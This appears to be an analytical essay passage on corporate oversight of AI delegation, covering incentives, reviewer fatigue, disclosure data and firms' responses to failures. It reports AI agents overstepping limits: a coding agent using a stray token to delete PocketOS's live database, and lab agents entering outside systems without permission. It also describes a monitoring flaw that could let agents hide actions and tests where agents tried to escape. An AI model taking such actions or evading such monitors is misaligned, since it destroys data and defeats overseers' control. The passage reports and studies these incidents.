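The board could pay managers for long-term results instead. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) examines how well this works for hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds whose managers typically take 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. It shows that a manager with no skill can imitate the record of a brilliant one for years.

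Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund that would earn 5% a year in safe bonds, and wants to appear to beat that return by 10%.

1. The manager sells contracts that will pay their buyers $110 million in total if the stock market falls below a certain level by a certain date. The level is low enough that buyers pay only $10 million for them.
2. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers.
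3. If the market stays above that level, the fund keeps the money and puts it in bonds, ending the year with $115.5 million before fees.
4. If the market falls below it, the buyers take everything.

At these prices the chance of collapse is at most one in 11 each year, so the fund has at least a 38.6% chance of lasting ten years (1/1.1¹⁰). Its record is perfect until it collapses. On average the manager adds nothing, because the false gains offset the risk of losing everything.

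Paying the bonus only after ten years does not help much. A fund that survives will have grown to $352 million, and the manager will collect $43.3 million. Foster and Young call this the expected bonus, but their calculation omits the 61% chance that the fund collapses first. Including that chance, the average bonus is about $16.7 million. Yearly management fees, by the same arithmetic, add an average of about $24 million. The total is about $41 million, almost the same as the manager would expect if the bonus were paid every year.

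Other remedies fail too. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund passes its previous peak, but this fund sets a new peak every year until it collapses. Making managers invest their own money does not remove the incentive either, because their stake still earns the ordinary return on average. Fines could work, but the manager would have to set the money aside in advance. A skilled manager could have earned high returns on that money, so a fine large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk would also keep out skilled ones.

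The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone, so investors need to know what the manager is doing. Foster and Young add that managers who deceive themselves produce the same records as managers who deceive others.

Like a hedge fund manager, a manager who cuts oversight reports steady gains and leaves out a small chance of a very large loss. In an ordinary company, the gains could be mistaken for skill for even longer, because the yearly gain is smaller. If dropping oversight raises a firm's results by 0.5% a year, and the risk is just large enough to cancel that gain on average, the firm has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a failure.

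But the hedge fund manager's gain is entirely false, whereas a company that replaces unnecessary checks with a reliable system really does save money. A company's board can also look inside the company and ask who can stop the system, when they last did so and how much the system can lose in a minute. Foster and Young's argument is a strong reason for boards to ask these questions, but a weaker reason to think that boards can't find out the answers.

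### Why attentive reviewers become more expensive

Even a manager who judges the risk correctly may find effective oversight expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, find that the pay needed to keep human reviewers attentive rises as AI systems become more reliable. Reviewers have to check output that is nearly always right, so someone who stops checking will rarely get caught.

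A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reviewer would pay $200 a month to avoid the effort of checking carefully. The firm can't see whether the reviewer is checking, so it offers a monthly bonus and withholds it if a serious error gets through. Each such error costs the firm $1 million.

| Months in which the AI makes a serious error | Bonus needed | Monthly loss that checking prevents |
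|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $400 | $500,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The careful reviewer collects the bonus every month, so in the last row the firm pays $40,000 to prevent $5,000 of expected losses. The firm will drop the reviewer, even though checking prevents 25 times as much harm as the effort costs.

According to the Wharton summary, a rational firm might respond by delaying its use of AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Delay would limit delegation, as the reply to the displacement argument predicts. The displacement argument predicts that firms will rely on the AI alone, which they could do without misjudging the risk. The summary also recommends systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know which outputs to check.

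Reviewers may also become less able to do the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the second problem in 1983. Mitchell and her co-authors add that developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If they train new systems on the approvals of tired reviewers, the systems may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

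One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an AI agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but their position paper does not measure how quickly oversight decays. They raise the training loop as a possibility, and some of their evidence is users' own accounts.

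If they are right, a firm can keep the same number of reviewers and lose much of its oversight, and the loss would not appear in its accounts until a rare error got through. One of their remedies is to plant known errors in the AI's work and see whether reviewers catch them. This would also reduce the bonus needed in the example. If the firm planted an error in half of all months and the reviewer could not tell it from a real one, $400 would again be enough.

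### Can higher productivity hide larger losses?

Managers who watch average performance may miss a change in the worst case. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay submitted for a student prize in risk management, argues that AI reduces everyday errors, but that employees who rely on the same system make the remaining errors at the same time.

Hatmi uses a standard formula for the variance of the total number of errors:

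variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 200 employees each make one decision, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. They make ten errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Now suppose AI lowers the error rate to 3.1% but raises the correlation between errors from zero to 0.1. The average falls to 6.2 errors, but the standard deviation rises to 11.2. A result two standard deviations above average therefore rises from about 16 errors to about 29.

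In Hatmi's computer simulation of an organisation with 200 employees, average errors fall by 38% and worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%, but a 54% gain in productivity hides the change. Hatmi calls the simulation a "stress test, not a forecast". It assumes that a crisis strikes in 8% of quarters, a rate taken from failures of large IT projects, and that AI becomes less reliable in those quarters. The rise in worst-case losses depends heavily on these assumptions.

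The 8% rate also seems too high for the danger to stay hidden. At that rate, a manager who stayed five years would have an 81% chance of experiencing at least one crisis, which is often enough to learn from. Hatmi answers that firms have not yet adopted AI widely enough for such crises to appear. That could be true, but then no firm's experience has tested the prediction.

According to the essay, its model understates the risk, but one of the limits it lists could make the model overstate it, since experiments have found that people who influence one another sometimes make better collective judgements. The assumption that people copy AI errors has better support. Hatmi cites a study of 758 consultants in which AI raised the quality of work by 40% on tasks that suited it and lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that did not. Such evidence makes shared errors plausible, but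 it does not show how much they would cost a firm.

In the simulation, requiring employees to record their own judgement before consulting the AI reduced worst-case losses by 36% and output by about 12%. Hatmi thinks few firms would accept this trade-off without regulation, partly because a start-up bears only about a tenth of its worst-case loss. That share is another assumption, though limited liability does cap what a firm's owners can lose.

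### Industries that keep rare risks in view

Some industries do prepare for disasters that most of their managers will never see. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. These arrangements don't depend on any one manager remembering the last disaster, but they don't prevent every failure, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

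Haldane proposed that the authorities set severe scenarios and that banks regularly test themselves against them and publish the results. He also supported "reverse" stress tests, which look for the conditions that would break a bank. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks in the United States and Britain have regularly set common scenarios for their largest banks and published the results. A company that relied on AI could run a reverse test by assuming that its system had caused a ruinous loss and asking which controls must have failed.

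Outside bodies play a large part in aviation, nuclear power and banking, and all three industries are heavily regulated. They show that firms can stay alert to rare risks, but not that competition alone would make them do so. Regulators can also suffer from disaster myopia. Haldane admitted that the tests the authorities required before 2007 had relied too heavily on the same calm decade as the banks' own models.

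## Can competitors see and learn from failures of AI delegation?

Most companies that hand work to AI have no outside body like those in aviation, nuclear power and banking, so they learn about their rivals' failures from the news, from company statements or not at all.

### Four tests of legibility

Four tests make it possible to compare how legible different failures are to outsiders:

- Dated: outsiders can say when the failure happened.
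- Priced: they can put a figure on the loss.
- Attributable: they can trace it to a particular system and to whoever was responsible for it.
- Public: people other than the firm and its victims find out.

| Failure | Dated | Priced | Attributable | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading crash (Knight Capital) | To the minute | Within two days | Yes, though the regulator's account took 14 months | Yes |
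| Software outage (CrowdStrike) | To the day | Partly, since the parties dispute the amounts | Yes, within three weeks | Yes |
| Slow fall in the quality of AI decisions | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |

A slow decline is hard to see even from inside the firm. Consider again the lender with 1,000 credit applications a month and a 3% error rate, and suppose its AI system gradually becomes less accurate until the rate is 4%. If the firm rechecked 200 decisions by hand, it would expect six errors at the old rate and eight at the new one, and chance alone often produces a difference of two. With 2,000 rechecked decisions, it would expect 60 errors or 80, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A lender that rechecked a tenth of its decisions would need 20 months to reach 2,000, and its competitors can't recheck any of them.

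### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of its customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

On 24 April 2026, Jeremy Crane was using Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing). *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which draws on an interview with Crane, reports that the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It searched an unrelated file and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, it used the token to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database and its backups.

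Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported that he called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they were part of the design and affected every customer. Railway did not ask for confirmation before the deletion and had not separated test systems from live ones. Crane said he had given the agent written safety rules and set it up as the vendors advise.

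Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed it to do anything, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, conceded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easy to grant more access than a task needed.

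Critics on social media blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* also partly blamed a decision to let an agent reach live systems. Cursor and Anthropic had not publicly addressed their part in the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

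These explanations are compatible. The loss happened because an agent acted without asking, had access to a powerful token and ran a command that could not be undone. Changing any one of these would have prevented or limited the loss. But Crane, Cooper and the critics each stressed a cause that somebody else would have had to fix.

Reports also conflict about whether PocketOS got its data back. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial backup with large gaps, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their speaking, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up "with all their data". Crane and Cooper were best placed to know, and they agree on this even though they had blamed each other, so PocketOS almost certainly got its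 data back after more than a day without it. The reports of lost data probably rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

The mistake remains in a reference source. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run collection of press reports, records that Railway helped recover the data. A manager who read only the OECD entry would overestimate the loss.

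Another Railway customer had lost data this way before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command on 13 April and losing their live data. The post does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed automatically. Anyone could have read it, but Railway added the 48-hour delay to the command only after Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views. Cooper said the improvements were already in development, so the publicity may only have sped them up. The public test is therefore a matter of degree, since a help forum post is much less public than a national news story.

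### The lost television season

In autumn 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a new season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. Several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The raw footage survived, so editors could start again.

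The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's account changed during the day. The channel first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then said that no agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. By mid-afternoon TV4 had concluded that "the human factor", not AI, was the cause. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* still described AI's role as disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 kept the details of its investigation private.

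Both accounts could be true, since giving an agent access to the only copy of a season is a human error. Competitors can see that the failure happened, but they know the loss only in days of work, and without more details they can't tell what caused it. A rival producer who believes Aftonbladet will keep agents off its servers, while one who believes TV4 will train its staff, and the only lesson both would draw is to test their backups.

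### What rivals need to know

In a 2010 study of companies and agencies that launch satellites, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot those lessons more slowly. But a failed launch happens at a known moment, destroys a rocket and cargo of known value, belongs to a known operator and attracts investigators. The finding may not carry over to failures that are harder to see.

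Jerker Denrell pointed out in 2003 that companies learn by observing the firms that still exist, so they see too few failures. Suppose ten firms hand their decisions to AI, and five double their profit from $1 million to $2 million while the other five close. Ten other firms keep making their own decisions and earn $1 million each. If the closed firms count as earning zero, both groups average $1 million, but an observer who looks only at surviving firms will conclude that delegating doubles profits. To judge the practice, a rival has to know how many firms tried it, how many of those failed, and why.

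Press reports of AI failures rarely explain the cause. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which its founders modelled on aviation's accident records. Aviation has specialist investigators who publish detailed findings, but the AI database depends on news articles, which usually lack the technical detail developers need to avoid the same mistake. They cite one exception, the case of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Transport regulators investigated and published their reports, and a researcher used the public record to identify 24 separate sources of risk.

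PocketOS is unusually well documented because Crane and Railway both published technical accounts. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer replied that they had added extra backups after reading Crane's post. But details get lost as a story spreads. In a later retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) mistakenly wrote that the agent had found a key for Amazon's cloud service instead of Railway's. Readers could still learn the general lesson about stray keys from this version, but the lesson about Railway's instant deletion no longer fit the story.

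People can also blame AI wrongly. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) told Railway that its AI agent had swapped a full database for an empty one after an outage in May 2026. Railway staff replied a week later that the data was still there and that the outage had corrupted the database's log. Someone who read only the first message would have wrongly learned to distrust the agent.

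A well-known failure does not always prevent similar ones. Five months after the PocketOS deletion, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The victim was one developer working on a personal project, so the incident is weak evidence of how companies had responded to the PocketOS deletion.

### Failures without an event

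Many of the harms that could follow from over-delegation are harder to notice than a deletion because they happen gradually and to people who never meet.

Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 2% of 50,000 applicants. Each of those 1,000 people sees only an ordinary rejection. The employer never finds out how well they would have done the job, so it has no record of the mistake. Richards and colleagues describe a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that made far more errors in use than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson answered that hospitals could adjust the system themselves. Each missed case or false alarm would have looked like an ordinary difficulty of medicine, and only a comparison across many patients could reveal the pattern.

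Lost skill takes even longer to become visible. In a 2025 IBM survey reported by Aquino, 60% of executives expected AI to erode decision-making in their organisations and 51% expected weaker critical thinking. The survey measured only expectations, and IBM sells services for managing AI. If the executives are right, the loss would not show up in a company's accounts until something went wrong. The same is true when reviewers stop paying attention.

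Harm to third parties can be obvious to the victims without hurting the firm. Others see it mainly when an outsider collects the cases. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. Firms' own monitoring found 24 (5%), and journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts exposed the rest.

The 5% figure probably understates how often firms detect their own failures, because the database leaves out problems that firms find and fix quietly. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that firms met the European Union's monitoring rule in 87.5% of cases where they found the failure themselves, compared with 5.3% of other cases. But how a failure came to light was one of the study's signs of compliance, so part of that gap comes from its method.

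### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. If competition punished every kind of AI failure, these companies should warn of every kind in their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by matching the 9,001 AI incidents they had collected to 18,229 filings by 328 companies.

1. AI models sorted each incident, and each passage about AI in the filings, into one of 24 types of risk. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, their labels agreed closely with a human's.
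2. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after.
3. For each of these, the researchers checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next report.

In 950 cases, about half, the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident. In 845 cases, it disclosed it both before and after. The risk first appeared in the filings after the incident in only 99 cases, about 5%, so companies seldom added a warning because something had gone wrong.

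Coverage varied much more by type of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. None of the 65 incidents that harmed the supply of reliable information matched a disclosed risk. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

Disclosure has improved, but unevenly. Filings missed 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. The share missed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26 for system failures, but only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since then for harms to society.

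Companies that only used someone else's AI system had warned of the risk in their filings beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that supplied the system. Most firms that delegate to AI are users, so the filings are least informative about the firms rivals would most want to learn from.

The matching was generous, since a vague warning that AI may make mistakes counted as disclosure of a later error, and the warning was usually unchanged or only loosely revised afterwards. The true coverage is therefore probably lower than half. But an omission does not necessarily break the rules, because one incident may be too small to matter to a company the size of Alphabet. The researchers also did not observe what each incident cost, so they cannot show that the omitted harms cost the companies nothing. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies mainly track the risks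 that cost them money. The omissions also limit how much share prices can respond to failures, since investors can't react to those they never hear about.

### Who has to answer for a failure

Richards and colleagues found little sign that attribution leads to accountability. In almost 45% of the 962 incidents, the same organisation had both built and used the AI system, which makes it easy to know whom to blame. Yet such cases made up only 33% of the incidents to which the database's editors had attached a response.

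The editors had been looking for official statements that companies volunteered, but only five of the 163 reports they tagged as responses qualified. The rest, about 97%, were reactions from other people or remarks that a journalist or regulator had extracted from the company. All five statements expressed an intention to learn, but none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

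The response also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when one of its AI products harmed another organisation, but published a blog post when its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to ordinary users. Richards and colleagues call this pattern tentative and warn that their database overrepresents surprising stories in English. Still, it suggests that customers with lawyers and large contracts get better answers than members of the public, as would be expected from market discipline.

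### Do firms learn to avoid only the visible failures?

These findings suggest that competition may teach firms to avoid visible failures but not less visible ones. Suppose a company has $1 million to spend on safeguards. Better backups would prevent $3 million of expected losses, all of which would fall on the company. A regular audit of its hiring system would prevent $5 million of harm, but $4.5 million of that falls on rejected applicants who will never know they were harmed. The company would gain $2 million from the backups and lose $500,000 on the audit, so it buys the backups, although the audit would prevent more harm.

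Competition can weed out firms whose errors lose them money, even if nobody understands those errors. A lender whose system approves too many bad loans will lose money even if nobody, including the lender, knows why, and better lenders will take its customers. But a lender that wrongly refuses good borrowers loses only profits it never sees, and the applicants bear much of the remaining harm. Competition would also work slowly against a small decline in quality, because a firm's savings on wages can cover the losses from some extra mistakes.

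There is also evidence that hidden failures can become visible. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to report their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' accuracy after an independent audit published them. In the researchers' own data, filings before 2024 missed 85% of incidents that reinforced discrimination or demeaned a group. Since then, filings have missed 3%. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new European rules, and the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two.

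In the mining and audit cases, someone outside the industry measured the harm and published it. These cases show that firms respond once a failure is visible, but not that competition makes failures visible. Competition can even make them harder to see. If outsiders expose most known failures, a firm can lower its risk of a scandal by saying less about where it uses AI, which is cheaper than making fewer mistakes.

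## Do firms restore human control after a failure?

A firm whose automation has visibly failed can respond in five ways, and it may combine several of them.

| Response | Example | Does a person regain control? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the automation | Zillow stopped trading houses | Only if people take over the task |
| Add human approval | Amazon reportedly made senior engineers approve some code | Yes |
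| Add automated safeguards | CrowdStrike began releasing updates in stages | Usually not |
| Narrow what the system can touch | OpenAI blocked internet access during training | No, though people set the boundary |
| Change nothing | Knight left its other systems alone after its 2011 loss | No |

A firm that withdraws automation after a failure does not necessarily return the work to people. Zillow and General Motors instead closed the businesses that had failed. Firms probably make no changes after a failure more often than the known cases suggest, because a firm that changes nothing has nothing to announce.

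### Why trading firms rely on limits and kill switches

Trading firms have faced this choice for longer than most, and they have largely chosen automated safeguards, though competition alone did not produce them. Before 2011, some American brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to the exchanges under the broker's name without any checks, a practice called naked access. Even an automatic check delays an order slightly, and these customers competed on fractions of a second, so a broker that insisted on checks could lose them to one that did not. The market access rule, which Knight later broke, ended naked access by requiring every broker to have checks.

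Trading firms now typically use several controls together:

- A check on each order rejects prices far from the last trade and quantities that are too large.
- A running limit blocks new orders once the firm's holdings or losses pass a threshold.
- A rate limit stops a system that sends far more orders than usual.
- A kill switch cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. A person can press it, or a rule can trigger it.

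Automated trading is too fast for people to approve each trade, as when Knight's system made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Human monitoring is also too slow. At the average pace of Knight's error, a supervisor who took 30 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop trading would have let through another $75 million of unwanted positions. Automatic limits avoid that delay, though people still set them, investigate the alarms and decide when trading can restart.

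These controls have drawbacks. Tight limits sometimes block good orders, which gives a firm a reason to loosen them after a few quiet years. A kill switch also doesn't reverse completed trades, so someone still has to decide how to dispose of what the firm has bought.

Firms outside finance have made similar choices. After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, the hosting company Railway made such deletions reversible for 48 hours but did not require a person to approve them.

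### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Human approval is more practical for software changes, which happen far less often than trades. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, one lasting six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and linked them to changes that engineers had made with AI tools. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

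Amazon disputes this. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon says only one of the incidents was related to AI, none involved AI-written code, and it does not require the sign-off. According to Wharton, Amazon attributed the AI-related incident to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information.

Based on the email, an Amazon executive probably at least planned tighter approval. The two accounts would be consistent if the rule applied to fewer people than the press reports implied, or if Amazon never put it into effect. Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, a blog post based on press reports, describes a "reset" that would have ended around June 2026. Because Amazon denies having the rule, it is hard to tell whether it lasted even that long.

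Rogelberg reports that Amazon kept investing in AI, planned $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $131 billion in 2025, and cut a further 16,000 staff in January. The cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik, whose post about the meeting drew wide attention, told her that he did not oppose using AI but wanted companies to find a middle ground between becoming obsolete without it and "blowing up businesses due to ill-judged deployments".

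### Klarna's return to human customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved back toward human customer service without a dramatic accident. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality", Fortune (2025) reported. Klarna began a pilot that recruited students, professionals and entrepreneurs to answer customers.

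Klarna's case shows that firms can notice a slow fall in quality, but the company restored much less human work than the headlines suggested. The chatbot still handled two thirds of inquiries, according to CX Dive, and one aim of the pilot with human agents was to replace outsourced workers Klarna already used. Klarna also kept its policy of not replacing most staff who left.

Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that, by early 2026, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. The company had also recast human help as a premium service, with the AI answering the easy questions. Sacra is a research firm summarising Klarna's own figures, so they need some caution. This account suggests that Klarna's return to human agents lasted, but only for a small and profitable part of the work.

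Klarna's human agents serve customers directly and do not oversee the chatbot. A customer can reach a person, but nobody checks the chatbot's answers before they go out.

### When output grows faster than review

A firm that does add human approval needs enough reviewers to keep up as its AI produces more. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a software company with several hundred engineers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

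The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment.

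The table converts those percentages into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. A firm can therefore increase its human oversight in absolute terms while people review a smaller share of its changes.

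The loss of review did not visibly damage the code. The company accepted proposed changes at almost the same rate as before, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, chosen partly because it was unusually keen on AI. Its engineers were not randomly assigned to use the tools, so the growth in output is more certain than AI's effect on it.

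Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code projects at 224 organisations that develop or use AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with one. But the gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor. Developers whom the paper calls fleet operators had a much lower review rate, 40% in projects that stayed active throughout, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of the pull requests AI agents submitted to popular public projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

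At the company that He and colleagues studied, software took over more of the review as the volume of changes grew, and late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A rule like the one reported at Amazon would face the same pressure. If AI-assisted output doubled in ten months, a company with such a rule would have to double the time senior engineers spent on approvals, accept shorter reviews or exempt some changes.

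### OpenAI and Anthropic after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Both companies sell AI agents, so their response is a good test of whether firms at the centre of the industry delegate less to AI after a failure.

OpenAI said in August that it had immediately paused runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and expand monitoring. It then restarted smaller training runs but kept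 its largest planned one on hold.

OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also told reporters the measures were part of a broader tightening and not just a reaction to the breach. At the same briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the technology and to prepare for similar work elsewhere. A company that feels such urgency about its rivals has a strong reason to keep its pauses short.

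In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. Condon adds that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, so the pause was not purely a response to customers or investors.

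OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had blocked internet access and tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

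Both pauses were short, the second lasting less than a week, but the tighter access and extra monitoring were meant to continue. Most of these measures restrict or monitor the agents automatically, without requiring people to approve their actions. OpenAI wrote in its August statement that it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards can keep up as the models improve.

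Automated monitoring can fail too. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. When the company listed its shares in November, he promised that it would pace training and deployment and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise doesn't cover how much of its own work Anthropic delegates to its models. In September, its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Financial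 Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

### The commercial aftermath

Both companies' revenue grew quickly in the July to September quarter, when OpenAI's agents caused their most publicised incident. The table combines the company filings and press reports available by early December.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | About $7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
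| Annualised revenue, end of September | About $50 billion | About $71 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (end of October) |

Anthropic published its revenue figures in connection with its share listing, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives the annualised figures. OpenAI's figures come from anonymous sources, and its second-quarter figure is calculated from reported growth of nearly 50%. The two companies also calculate revenue differently, so it is better to compare their growth than their size.

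Demand for delegation helped OpenAI grow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery against Anthropic to new models, price cuts and a greater focus on agents that automate customers' work. The organisations whose systems the agents entered had reason to be angry, but they were not necessarily customers. The incidents also arose in training and testing, so customers could see them as the developer's problem rather than a fault in the product.

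OpenAI's growth then stalled. *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* (Gupta) reports that the company missed its internal target for the quarter and attributes this to the weak initial response to its new models. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, which would have required 40% growth in December alone. The company also cut a fundraising target from about $30 billion to about $20 billion.

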